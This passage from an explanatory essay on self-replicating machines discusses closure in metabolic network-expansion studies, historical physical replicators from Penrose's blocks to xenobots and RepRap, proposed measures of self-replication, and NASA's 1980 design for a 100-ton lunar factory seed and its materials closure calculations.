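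The size of a starting set also depends on what it has to produce. Seeds that had to reach every compound in a network contained 28 percent of its compounds on average, while seeds that only had to make the ingredients for growth contained about 2 percent. Likewise, a kit that can keep growing may be far smaller than one that can make everything a modern economy makes.

### Network expansion in metabolism

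The largest calculations of capability closure concern the origin of life. In a method called network expansion, biochemists start with a few simple compounds, apply all known metabolic reactions, and see which other compounds they can produce.

In *Remnants of an Ancient Metabolism without Phosphate*, Goldford, Hartman and colleagues (2017) used it to ask whether early chemistry could have done without phosphate. Cells now depend on phosphate for DNA and for energy, but on the early Earth most of it was locked up in minerals. They took 6,880 reactions among 5,944 compounds from a database that pools the biochemistry of all organisms, and started with eight compounds: water, carbon dioxide, bicarbonate, hydrogen sulfide, ammonia, nitrogen, formate and acetate. The expansion stopped at 260 compounds and 315 reactions. Those compounds are only about 4 percent of the ones in the database, but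 they include ten of the twenty amino acids in proteins.

As in the five-tool example, some starting items mattered much more than others. The network hardly grew when the researchers tried carbon dioxide and hydrogen as the carbon and energy source, without formate or acetate. But several similar acids, such as pyruvate, could replace formate and acetate.

The first run allowed every reaction, however much energy it needed. Goldford and colleagues then excluded reactions that needed more than a chosen amount. With any limit below 55 kilojoules per mole, the network shrank to less than 12 percent of its previous size because oxalate and acetate could no longer join to form oxaloacetate. The researchers then added pantetheine, a simpler relative of a molecule that modern cells use to drive such reactions. This lowered the energy barrier by 33 kilojoules per mole, enough for the network to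 keep expanding under conditions that are realistic for cells. When they also let simple substitutes replace several other modern helper molecules, the network grew to 814 compounds.

*Phosphates as Energy Sources to Expand Metabolic Networks* objects that the phosphate-free network cannot make ribose or nucleobases, both components of RNA. The objection is fair for the network of 260 compounds, but the one with 814 includes ribose and the nucleobase uracil. The assumption that the substitutes would have worked well enough in practice is weaker.

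Goldford and four colleagues tried again in 2024 with 12,262 reactions, this time including phosphate. According to ELSI, the Tokyo institute where several of them worked, the expansion again stalled after a few compounds. The obstacle was ATP, which cells use to carry energy, because every reaction sequence that makes ATP also uses some. The researchers changed eight reactions so they could run on polyphosphate, a simple inorganic compound similar to the reactive part of ATP. The network then reached nearly all the core metabolism of modern life.

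Living cells never face this obstacle, because each one inherits some ATP from its parent. In the *Acinetobacter* model, the standard growth medium can sustain a cell that is already working, but network expansion from that medium reaches just 31 percent of the compounds and none of the ingredients for growth. An existing industry could likewise contain thousands of such loops without anyone noticing, because the machines needed to make the next machines are already there.

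Researchers got past the obstacle in the 2017 metabolic study by adding an item to the starting set, and past the one in the 2024 study by changing some rules. The designer of an industrial kit has the same choice. If making motors requires a motor, the designer can include one in the kit or find a cruder process that makes the first motor without one.

### Autocatalytic sets

Chemists have a related concept, the **autocatalytic set**, which is a group of reactions that can sustain itself. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, much as a lathe helps make a part and is still there afterward. In an autocatalytic set, the reactions can build all their ingredients from a given supply of simple "food" molecules, and each reaction has a catalyst that is either in the food or made by the group. *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism* reports such a set within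 a reconstruction of primordial metabolism. The set has 120 reactions and makes only one amino acid, cysteine.

If we treat ore as the food and tools as the catalysts, the five-tool industry is autocatalytic, because its tools can make every tool in it. Many chemical reactions proceed slowly without a catalyst, and the first traces of product can then speed them up, but lathes do not form by themselves, so ore alone produces nothing. An autocatalytic industry could therefore continue once it exists, but someone still has to find a seed to start it.

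### The missing list of rules

These calculations are only as reliable as their lists of rules. Biologists have spent decades compiling their lists, which still have gaps. More than a third of the reactions in the 2017 study had no energy estimate, and the list in the 2024 study needed added steps that no known organism uses. Nobody has compiled a comparable list for industry, so nobody can calculate the smallest industrial seed.

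A partial list of rules could still be useful, because adding a rule never makes a closure smaller, just as adding an item never does. If every rule on the list works, any seed found with it is a real seed, and adding the missing rules can only lead to smaller ones. For instance, if a furnace could make its own mold from the sand around it, the furnace alone would be a seed in the five-tool industry.

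A rule that leaves out a requirement is more dangerous. If making a robot arm takes a mold as well as a lathe and a motor, the pairs FL and LM are no longer seeds, and a crate packed with either would fail after it landed. Such omissions are easy to make. For example, the rule "A furnace and a mold make a lathe" leaves out how the castings are measured, how the screw threads are cut, and where the bearings come from.

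## What replicating machines have been given ready-made

A replicator's **parts environment** is the materials, components and order that surround it and that it need not make itself. The smallest possible starting kit depends on what this environment supplies. In the five-tool industry, the smallest kits contain two tools. If finished motors were available at the site, a lathe alone would be enough, because a lathe and a motor can make a robot arm, and the lathe and the arm can make the rest. If finished lathes were available too, no starting kit would be needed.

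NASA's 1980 study gave an example, retold by Freitas and Merkle, of a factory robot that replicates. One conveyor belt brings robots that are 99.99 percent finished and lack only a fuse, and another brings fuses. A working robot puts a fuse into each unfinished robot, which then works too. This is replication, although all the robot can do is insert a fuse.

Something similar happened to a virus in the 1960s, when the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman kept its RNA, a strand 4,500 nucleotides long, in a test tube with a steady supply of nucleotides and the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer had to encode that enzyme or a protective coat, so shorter strands, which were copied faster, took over. Within seventy generations, the strands were down to 220 nucleotides. They could not get shorter because the enzyme had to recognize a strand before copying it, and they could not survive outside the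 tube.

Engineers have built self-replicating machines since the 1950s. In every case, people had already solved much of the problem when they prepared the surroundings.

### Wooden blocks and toy trains

In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, made a physical replicator from two parts. Early estimates of the number needed were much higher. Freitas and Merkle report Kemeny's figure of at least 32,000 parts for the body of von Neumann's kinematic machine, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought a replicator might need about 100,000.

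The Penroses cut two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood or a hard rubber called vulcanite, and set them on a track where they could slide but not pass each other. When someone shakes the track, loose blocks bump together without joining. If the track also holds an A and a B already hooked together, the tilt of this pair tips its neighbors into position to hook together too. The new pairs always have the same order as the original, AB or BA.

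Lionel Penrose later designed columns of five blocks that could move around on a flat surface. According to Freitas and Merkle, they reproduce from a seed of two columns hooked together. When a loose column joins one side, it releases one of the two hooks that hold the seed together. A fourth column then joins and releases the other hook, and the group splits down the middle into two pairs.

People supplied the blocks, the track and the energy of the shaking. They also found shapes that behave this way, which was the hardest part. The mathematician Edward Moore, who built a copy of the simplest version in 1962, suggested that anyone who doubted Penrose's ingenuity try designing the blocks themselves.

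In 1958, the chemist Homer Jacobson demonstrated self-replication with a model railway. Two kinds of engine, heads and tails, ran around a loop of track with several sidings. Nothing happened until Jacobson put a head and a tail together on one siding. The pair could then detect passing engines and switch the track to send one of each onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Every head already carried the instructions for doing this, so the pair never had to copy them. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Jacobson considered adding a way to copy the instructions but did not build it.

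Jacobson wrote that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, whereas his train models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested scoring such models for elegance, with higher scores for simpler parts and surroundings.

### Robots that assemble kits

Gregory Chirikjian's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University began building self-replicating robots in the early 2000s. Freitas and Merkle quote the laboratory's definition of self-replication, in which a robot assembles an exact, working copy of itself "from passive components". Students designed the first of these robots in 2002, and people steered them by remote control.

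The next step was the LEGO robot by Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian, to which Menezes and Kabamba applied their seed-finding algorithms. Jones and Straub (2017), in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, describe it as semi-autonomous and its replication as supervised. It works in this order:

1. The robot completes an assembly station by connecting its units, then pushes a chassis into place there. The station attaches a controller to the chassis.
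2. The robot picks up a gripper and uses it to complete a second station, which has hooks and a motorized pulley.
3. It hangs a pair of tracks on the hooks and brings over the chassis, now fitted with a motor and sensor unit.
4. The second station joins the chassis to the tracks, and the robot takes the finished copy off the hooks.

Menezes and Kabamba list the supplies for each step, which come to 16 kinds of ready-made component. Only five end up in the copy: the chassis, the controller, the motor and sensor unit, and the left and right tracks. The other eleven are for equipment outside the robot, namely the gripper and the stations.

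Later robots from the laboratory relied less on people or on complicated parts. One fully autonomous robot consisted of four subsystems: a controller, two treads, and a gripper with sensors. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) used six simpler subsystems in partly structured surroundings and argued that designers should prefer many simple parts to a few complex modules.

The controller remained the most complex part, and the laboratory tried two alternatives to supplying it ready-made. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that uses no computer. Suthakorn and Chirikjian worked on robots that copy their own control circuits by inspecting the original, the method that von Neumann had avoided. The circuit elements still came from factories.

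### Drifting tiles and swiveling cubes

A robot that needs each part in a known place depends on someone to put the parts there. In 2005 Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson at MIT removed this requirement by letting their parts drift at random on a cushion of air. The parts were flat tiles with latches and simple electronics. A string of five tiles caught passing tiles one at a time, released any that did not match its own pattern, and separated from the copy when it was complete.

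The tiles could arrive in any order because each could detect its neighbors and stay attached or release accordingly. The designers had simplified the surroundings somewhat by making the tiles more complex.

In the same year, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built robots from identical ten-centimeter cubes. Each cube is split diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other, and has electromagnets on its faces to grip other cubes. A tower of four cubes bends over, picks up a new cube from a fixed feeding point, and sets it down beside itself. It repeats this until there is a second tower, which helps with its own construction once it is tall enough. The process takes about two and a half minutes.

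A person had to keep placing new cubes at the feeding points. Every cube also contained a motor, a computer and the complete program for replication, so the tower made neither hardware nor software. The Engineer, a trade magazine, reported that a robot on Mars might carry spare cubes to repair or rebuild itself. Such a robot could do this only until the spares ran out.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

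Unlike all of these, RepRap machines make parts as well as assembling or gripping them. Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005. A RepRap is a desktop 3D printer with a freely available design. It melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers, and it can print many of the parts for another RepRap, including brackets and gears.

The early models printed roughly half of their own parts, if nuts, bolts and washers are left out. This somewhat overstates the machine's contribution, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. The owner still has to buy the motors, metal rods, heater, circuit boards and plastic thread.

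The owner also has to assemble the printer, which takes what Jones and Straub call "significant human involvement". They suggest adding robot arms to do this. They point out that without some means of assembly, a printer would have to print a whole machine in one piece that fits inside it, so each generation would be smaller than the last.

RepRap machines have multiplied outside the laboratory. The project estimated that people had built about 4,500 of them within two and a half years. They could do this because they lived in an industrial economy where motors and circuit boards were cheap and easy to order.

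### Living cells and robots that absorb modules

Xenobots are clumps of frog cells, less than a millimeter across, whose shapes a computer can design. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that xenobots could not replicate, but results published late that year showed that they could. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard put swimming clumps into a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog stem cells. The clumps pushed loose cells into piles as they swam. Within about five days, the larger piles developed into new clumps that could swim and make piles of their own.

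The process usually died out after a generation or two. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a better parent shape, a C that gathers cells in its opening like a snowplow. This shape extended the process to as many as four generations.

Xenobots, which are built from frog cells, had the most sophisticated parts of any demonstration. A frog cell can stick to its neighbors, grow the tiny hairs that xenobots swim with, and live for days on its own yolk. The parent xenobots made no cells, so the researchers had to take fresh ones from frog embryos for each generation. Von Neumann had warned that parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, and frog cells are close to that capable.

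Another group at MIT, around Neil Gershenfeld, has been trying to simplify the parts. *More Recent Developments* describes a 2017 proposal by Will Langford and colleagues to build replicators from 13 types of part, which provide structure, flexibility, electronics or movement. In 2022 Amira Abdel-Rahman, Gershenfeld and colleagues presented robots that move like inchworms across a lattice of small modules and add more modules to it. The robots are made of modules too, so in principle they can also assemble more robots, or larger ones, but they do not make the modules.

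In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described a process they call robot metabolism. Their module is a motorized bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. Loose bars crawl together into flat shapes, which can fold into three-dimensional robots. One tetrahedral robot picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster. These robots grow and improve themselves more than they replicate, and people still had to make every bar.

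The table compares what people provided in each case.

| Demonstration | Types of part supplied | Most complex part supplied | Tasks left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's simplest blocks, 1957 | 2 | Shaped block | Cutting the blocks, hooking the first pair together, shaking the track |
| Jacobson's trains, 1958 | 2, plus track | Engine with built-in instructions | Building the engines, laying the track, placing the first pair |
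| LEGO robot by Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian | 16 | Programmed controller | Making and positioning the parts, supervising |
| Griffith's tiles, 2005 | 2 | Tile with latches and electronics | Making and programming the tiles, running the air table |
| Zykov's cubes, 2005 | 1 | Cube with motor, computer and program | Making the cubes, refilling the feeding points |
| RepRap, from 2008 | Dozens | Circuit board with microchips | Buying the unprinted parts, assembly, wiring, adjustment |
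| Xenobots, 2021 | 1 | Living cell | Taking cells from embryos, renewing the dish |
| MIT's modular robots, 2022 | A few | Motorized joint with electronics | Making and programming the modules |
| Columbia's bars, 2025 | 1 | Bar with motors and controller | Making the bars, directing their movements |

Replicating machines that need few types of part tend to need sophisticated parts. Penrose's blocks are the main exception, since both types are plain pieces of wood, but they can only make more pairs of blocks.

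### Measuring the degree of self-replication

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much of the work a replicator does itself. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, reports that Freitas and Merkle identified 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ. Several concern the parts, including how many there are, how many types there are, and how many parts the machine has to import. They also suggest measuring the complexity of the parts by the average number of bits needed for a blueprint of each type. By this measure, Zykov's cubes would score far worse than Penrose's blocks, even though the cubes are all of one type.

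Lee, Moses and Chirikjian combined several of these ideas into one number. Each subsystem has a complexity C, which in Lee and Chirikjian's simple version is a count of active elements and interconnections. As Jones and Straub report it, the degree of self-replication is

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

where C_min and C_max are the complexities of the simplest and the most complex subsystem, C_total is the sum, and C_ave is the average. The first factor is highest when the subsystems are equally complex, the second is simply the number of subsystems, and the third is highest when they are simple.

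Suppose a robot has a total complexity of 100:

- With four subsystems of complexity 25, D = 1 × 4 × 1/25 = 0.16.
- With 100 parts of complexity 1, D = 1 × 100 × 1 = 100.
- With 39 parts of complexity 1 and one controller of complexity 61, D = 1/61 × 40 × 1/2.5 = 0.26.

A single complicated controller therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of using simple parts elsewhere. That seems right, since the controller would be the hardest part for the robot to make. But counting active elements misses other kinds of difficulty. For example, few workshops could make a precision ball bearing, even though it has no active elements.

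The formula also leaves out the surroundings, although Lee and colleagues have a separate measure for the difficulty of the assembly task, based on entropy. Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, start from the surroundings instead. They compare how common a system becomes over time if it is present at the start with how common it becomes if it is not:

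R = log (total presence with the system / total presence without it)

Adding the system increases how many there will be if R is positive and makes no difference if R is zero.

This makes self-replication a matter of degree that depends on the setting. Adams and Lipson expect a LEGO robot from Chirikjian's laboratory to score well when its parts and track are in place, and about zero anywhere else. They also simulated a version of Penrose's blocks in which loose blocks had a one percent chance per collision of tipping over by themselves. R ranged from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69, depending on where the first pair stood in the row. With the original blocks, R is infinite because a pair forms only if another is already present.

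R seems to be a poor guide to industrial ability, since it gives two pieces of plywood an infinite score. It also does not distinguish an unlimited store of parts from a person who keeps refilling a feeding point. Lee and colleagues are stricter and do not call a system self-replicating if an outside agent controls any part of the process.

*More Recent Developments* describes a simpler idea that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had in 1967. He used the German word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything outside a replicator that it needs in order to work, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The simpler the frame, the more autonomous the replicator. Zuse wanted to simplify the frame by standardizing parts, but he was willing to leave the control system in it, even though people might then doubt that the machine was really copying itself. He started to build an automatic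 assembly machine along these lines but gave up in 1974. For planning a shipment to the Moon, a list of what is in the frame would probably be more useful than D or R, because everything on the list has to be shipped or already be at the landing site.

### The fallacy of the substrate

Freitas and Merkle treat replication as a kind of manufacturing, in which a machine is self-replicating if its products are copies of itself, whatever the inputs are. They regard the conclusion that none of these machines really replicated as a case of the **fallacy of the substrate**, the mistake of defining or describing replication without reference to the inputs, or substrate.

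Freitas and Merkle's best argument for allowing ready-made parts is that organisms use them too. People cannot make about ten of the amino acids they need, and some parasitic microbes cannot make any. If using ready-made parts disqualified a replicator, hardly any living thing would qualify. Freitas and Merkle add that machines that depend on such parts are easier to build, and probably safer, because people can cut off the supply.

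This is convincing as a point about definitions, and Penrose's blocks did replicate in 1957. But enthusiasts also ignore the substrate when they announce that a robot has copied itself without mentioning that it started from finished robotic cubes.

The argument does not show that a machine is any closer to closure. The roboticist Aristides Requicha, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observed that the last step of replication may be trivial compared with making the components. The comparison with organisms is also weaker here, because the amino acids in a person's food come from other organisms, which also reproduce. The living world as a whole therefore makes its own ready-made parts from sunlight, air and minerals, whereas the chips in Zykov's cubes come from factories that the cubes cannot copy.

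Machines built from ready-made parts can multiply only as fast as those parts are supplied. If a factory delivers 40 cubes a day, the number of four-cube towers can increase by at most ten a day, no matter how many towers there already are or how quickly they work. Their number grows in a straight line instead of doubling, so we can't use the two and a half minutes a tower takes to copy itself to estimate how fast an industry of such machines could grow. More RepRap printers can print more plastic brackets, so the limit doesn't apply to those parts, but it still applies to the printers' motors and microchips.

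## Closure of matter, energy and information in a factory

A system without ready-made parts has to make both the parts and the machines that make them. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report on NASA's 1980 summer study, treats a factory as closed if its output covers its own structure and needs.

### Three kinds of closure and three tests

A factory needs closure of three kinds:

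- **Matter closure:** it can extract, shape and assemble every material and part that it contains.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to do this work.
- **Information closure:** it can direct all the work without instructions from outside.

Engineers can then apply three tests to each part on the factory's list:

- **Qualitative closure:** the factory can make the part at all.
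- **Quantitative closure:** it can make enough of them.
- **Throughput closure:** it can make them fast enough.

Suppose a factory contains 2,000 ball bearings and must copy itself within a year. Its one grinding machine makes four bearings a day. The factory has qualitative closure, because the grinder can make every type of bearing it needs, and quantitative closure, because there is enough steel for 2,000 of them. But the grinder makes only 1,460 bearings in a year, so the factory lacks throughput closure. It could still copy itself in 500 days if nothing wore out. If four old bearings failed each day, all the grinder's output would go to replacements and the factory would never copy itself.

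A factory is closed if it gathers and processes its own supplies. It still takes in ore and sunlight and gives off slag and waste heat. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish it from an isolated system in physics, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings and could not replicate without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

The **Tukey ratio** is the mass of inputs that must come from outside the factory divided by the total mass of inputs needed for replication. A fully closed factory has a ratio of zero. A factory that needs 100 tons of inputs to copy itself, four of them from outside, has a ratio of 4 percent. The ratio gives little indication of how hard the outside items would be to make.

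### Ford's River Rouge plant

Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, begun in 1918, came close to a narrower kind of closure. According to Freitas and Merkle, it could make and assemble nearly every part of a car. Ore, limestone and lumber came from Ford's own mines, quarries and mills in northern Michigan, and coal from its fields in West Virginia and Kentucky. The 1,100-acre site produced its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines, and had a hundred miles of internal railroad to move materials. Freitas and Merkle also say the rubber came from Ford's plantations in Brazil, but those plantations never supplied more than a small part of what the company used.

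The Rouge came close to closure for cars, which is different from closure for the plant itself. A car contains no blast furnace or rolling mill, so a factory can make every part of a car and still be unable to make another factory. The plant also depended on tens of thousands of workers for skill and direction, and it didn't grow their food or build their houses.

A whole economy is a better example of closure. The systems engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argued that American factories as a group can clearly produce more factories, since nothing else could explain where the existing ones came from. Freitas and Merkle accept this as proof that full closure of matter and energy is possible. They answer the objection that the economy includes people by arguing that a system that makes all its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

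The argument that United States industry is a closed system seems right for matter and energy. But if people control the factories from outside, the factories lack information closure, and if people are part of the system, it must also feed, house and train them. The United States also imports some of its materials, so the argument works best for the world economy. It shows that closure is possible at that size, but not how much smaller a closed system could be.

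### Closure engineering

The mathematician Edward Moore described much of the method in 1956, when he proposed "artificial living plants" that would make more of themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote his advice to choose a list of materials, work out how to make them all automatically, and keep the list as short as possible.

The NASA team developed this into a procedure that it called **closure engineering**. In outline, it goes like this:

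1. List everything that the factory contains or uses.
2. Compare the list with what the factory can make.
3. Add a machine to fill each gap, or change the design so that the gap disappears.
4. Add the new machines' own parts and supplies to the list, and return to step 2.

Calculating capability closure means starting with a kit and working out what it can eventually make. Closure engineering works backward from a finished factory to find what else it would need.

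The team's full version has eleven questions. They cover whether the factory can assemble its machines and subassemblies, make its parts, extract its materials and mine its minerals, and whether it can transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. The engineers answer each question once for each of the three tests, which makes 33 checks per round. When no gaps remain, they go through the design again to remove surplus capacity. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that the procedure is cumbersome.

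The obvious danger is that it never ends. Let m be the average number of new parts that each part adds to the design, because of the equipment needed to make it. A design that starts with N parts gains mN in the first round, m²N in the next, and so on. If m is less than 1, the total is

N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m).

A design with 1,000 parts therefore grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5, and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, each round adds at least as many parts as the one before, and the design never closes.

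In practice, m should fall as the list gets longer, because a new machine mostly uses screws, shafts and motors that are already on it. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro made a related argument in *Self-Replicating Systems*, a 1980 NASA engineering study that Freitas and Gilbreath summarize. Taking apart every machine in existence would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical. The number of machines needed to make them should be even smaller, because some machines can make several kinds of part. They applied the same reasoning to materials, noting that a single process can yield both silicon and oxygen.

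This is a convincing argument that the list has an end, because at worst it grows to include all of the world's industry. But a seed that large would be useless. The argument also leaves out parts such as microchips, each of which takes many specialized machines to make.

Adding machines does not always solve a throughput problem either. If the grinder contains 100 of the factory's 2,000 bearings, a second grinder raises the number needed to 2,100, but the two make 2,920 a year, which closes the gap. If each grinder contained 1,500 bearings, its yearly output of 1,460 would be less than a copy of itself would need, and each added grinder would increase the shortage. The engineer would then have to accept slower copying or find another way to make bearings.

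Freitas and Merkle compare closure engineering to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. "This sentence contains … letters" has 27 letters without the number. Filling in "twenty-seven" brings the total to 38. Changing the number to "thirty-eight" leaves the total at 38, so the sentence is now true. This procedure misses a shorter true sentence, "This sentence contains thirty-six letters." Closure engineering can likewise produce a factory that achieves closure but is not the smallest one that could.

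### How NASA came to design a lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design a closed factory came out of NASA's worry that it had fallen behind in computing. In 1977 and 1978 a study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan concluded that the agency was five to fifteen years behind the leading edge. This led to the Woods Hole workshop, which calculated the figures of 6,000 years and 20 years, and then to a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. The summer study cost just under $1 million.

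According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders informally decided to avoid self-replication because it was too controversial. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the group in the third week and insisted that someone address it. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and von Tiesenhausen then formed their own team and worked on two factory designs.

One design, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, is for a factory that makes complete copies of itself. It has four main sections. The first mines and refines raw materials, and the second turns them into parts. The parts then go either to a production plant, which makes goods for export, or to what the designers called a universal constructor, which builds the next factory. This constructor is less general than von Neumann's. It has a fixed station and mobile machines that carry parts to a new site and assemble them there. The fixed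 station also holds the master computer.

Each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods, so three generations of copying bring the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The designers limited the number of copies so that the factories wouldn't run out of space and materials.

The drawback is size, since the design may need gigawatts of power, as much as a large city uses. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro ruled out a nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy, and chose solar cells covering tens of square kilometers. Each factory also has to make the solar cells for its copies.

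### The 100-ton seed

The other design, mainly by Freitas, is the 100-ton seed that unpacks itself and spreads outward. It begins as a disk 120 meters across. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disk, deliver the soil, and put the waste back along the pit's inner edge, where the factory can later expand over it. A chemical sector refines the soil, a fabrication sector makes parts, and an assembly sector builds machines from them. Solar cells form a canopy over the whole site.

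| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

Freitas and Gilbreath left the plant that makes electronics out of the total. They put its mass at three tons, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to their report, puts it at seven.

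The team chose the figure of 100 tons rather than deriving it from the design. It picked that mass partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly as much, and partly because Frosch and others had already been using the number in public. The figure also fell between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for factories that could copy only part of themselves and 433 tons for a self-replicating interstellar probe. The detailed estimates came later, and they show at most that 100 tons is not obviously wrong.

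The seed probably could not be much smaller without a new design. The smallest acid plant likely to work like a scaled-down large one weighs about a ton, and the seed has two of 1.25 tons each.

The team also chose the replication time, one year, as a trial value. This is a working year, which the team counts as two calendar years in its growth table, presumably because the solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. Unpacking the seed takes the first working year. If every factory then builds one copy per working year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, with a combined output of 51,200 tons a year.

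The report's text gives a far more optimistic figure of about a million tons a year after "just 10 years". This figure requires all the existing factories to work together on one copy at a time, so that N factories finish the next one in 1/N of a year and it immediately starts to help. The arithmetic is sound, but construction work can rarely be divided so neatly, and the ten years still amount to twenty calendar years.

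### Calculating materials closure from lunar soil

The team studied materials most carefully. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, estimates that a factory able to extract all 84 elements commonly used in American industry would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some are so rare on the Moon. The team therefore looked for the shortest list of elements that would be enough.

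One small-scale example of closure engineering began with the elements needed for structures, building materials, electronics and magnets. It then added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, and so on until the list stopped growing. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 additional process chemicals.

It converged partly because the team changed the chemistry whenever the usual method required a scarce material. The factory dissolves rock in hydrofluoric acid to separate the metals. It gets the fluorine for this acid by treating apatite, a phosphate mineral, with sulfuric acid. Chemical plants on Earth make sulfuric acid with a platinum or vanadium catalyst, but both metals are scarce in lunar soil, so the team suggested iron oxide or powdered ceramic instead. Making nitric acid normally requires platinum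 too. The team replaced that process with an electric spark through nitrogen and oxygen, although the yield is 2.5 percent at best.

One item on the list, the boron the factory needs to make chips, remained doubtful because nobody had identified a boron ore on the Moon. The team said it could not specify the extraction process until someone did.

The next step was to calculate how much soil the factory would have to process. The **extraction ratio** of an element is the number of kilograms of soil that contain enough of it for one kilogram of factory. For element n,

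Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one relative to demand sets the ratio R for the whole system.

For example, suppose a factory is 30 percent aluminum and 0.1 percent hydrogen by mass. Soil from the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains, is 6.8 percent aluminum and about 0.0055 percent hydrogen. At the team's assumed extraction efficiency of 93 percent, each kilogram of factory requires 4.7 kilograms of soil to supply its aluminum but almost 20 to supply its hydrogen, so the need for hydrogen roughly quadruples the amount of soil that must be dug.

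If the factory processes less soil than this, it obtains only part of its hydrogen. The team defined materials closure as the share of the product's mass that the processed soil can supply. With five kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and enough of every other element, closure would be 99.9 percent, but the factory would have only a quarter of the hydrogen it needs, and its chemistry would stop.

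The team calculated R for three lists of elements. It took the lists for American industry and average resource use from consumption statistics, and made its own estimate of the list for the lunar factory.

| List | Number of elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average use of nonrenewable resources, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 |
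| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

All three lists reach 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few percent require most of the digging, so the team thought importing them from Earth might be cheaper. Where full closure is necessary, Freitas and Zachary (1981) advise matching the design as closely as possible to the local soil. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* follows this advice but uses a trial value of 40 instead of 45, so the design falls slightly short by the team's calculation.

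At a ratio of 40 tons of soil per ton of product, the factory processes 4,000 tons of soil to make a 100-ton copy. The team checked whether this would supply enough of each element. Iron, aluminum, silicon and oxygen were plentiful, and even the four kilograms of boron would be more than enough. Hydrogen was barely sufficient, since the soil contains about 200 kilograms and the factory needs 190, mostly for water, ammonia and sulfuric acid. That leaves ten kilograms, or 5 percent of the supply, for spills and leaks. The team conceded that a major leak could seriously endanger the factory.

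Even this margin is uncertain, because the factory would get 200 kilograms only if it extracted all the hydrogen from the soil it processes. At 93 percent efficiency it would get 186 kilograms, which is less than it needs. Soil from the maria contains slightly more hydrogen than the average the team used, enough to bring the supply back to about 204 kilograms. The factory could also process more soil, look for places rich in hydrogen, copy itself more slowly, or import a little hydrogen.

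*Lunar Demandite* (2022), a more recent study of how to build a spacecraft from lunar resources, similarly describes the Moon as deficient in copper, sodium and the halogens, which include fluorine and chlorine. It suggests substituting other materials or recycling reagents brought from Earth. The NASA design avoids copper by using aluminum wire, but its refining process depends on recycling sodium, fluorine and chlorine.

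The calculation checks that no element is hopelessly scarce. A full proof of materials closure would require the mass of every element in every machine, which the team said was beyond the scope of its study.

### Arguing for parts closure without a list

A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and valve in the seed and show that the factory could make each one in time. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest system. The seed was complex, and its design was not detailed enough for such a list.

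*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* offers what the team called a plausibility argument. Complicated machines on Earth consist largely of the same kinds of part, such as bolts, shafts, gaskets, pipes and wheels, so a factory that can make each of these can probably make most of what it contains. The team thought four processes would be enough. A robot would cast parts in plaster or heat-resistant molds, a laser would cut and finish them, a vacuum chamber would deposit thin sheets of metal, and an extruder would spin basalt into insulating thread.

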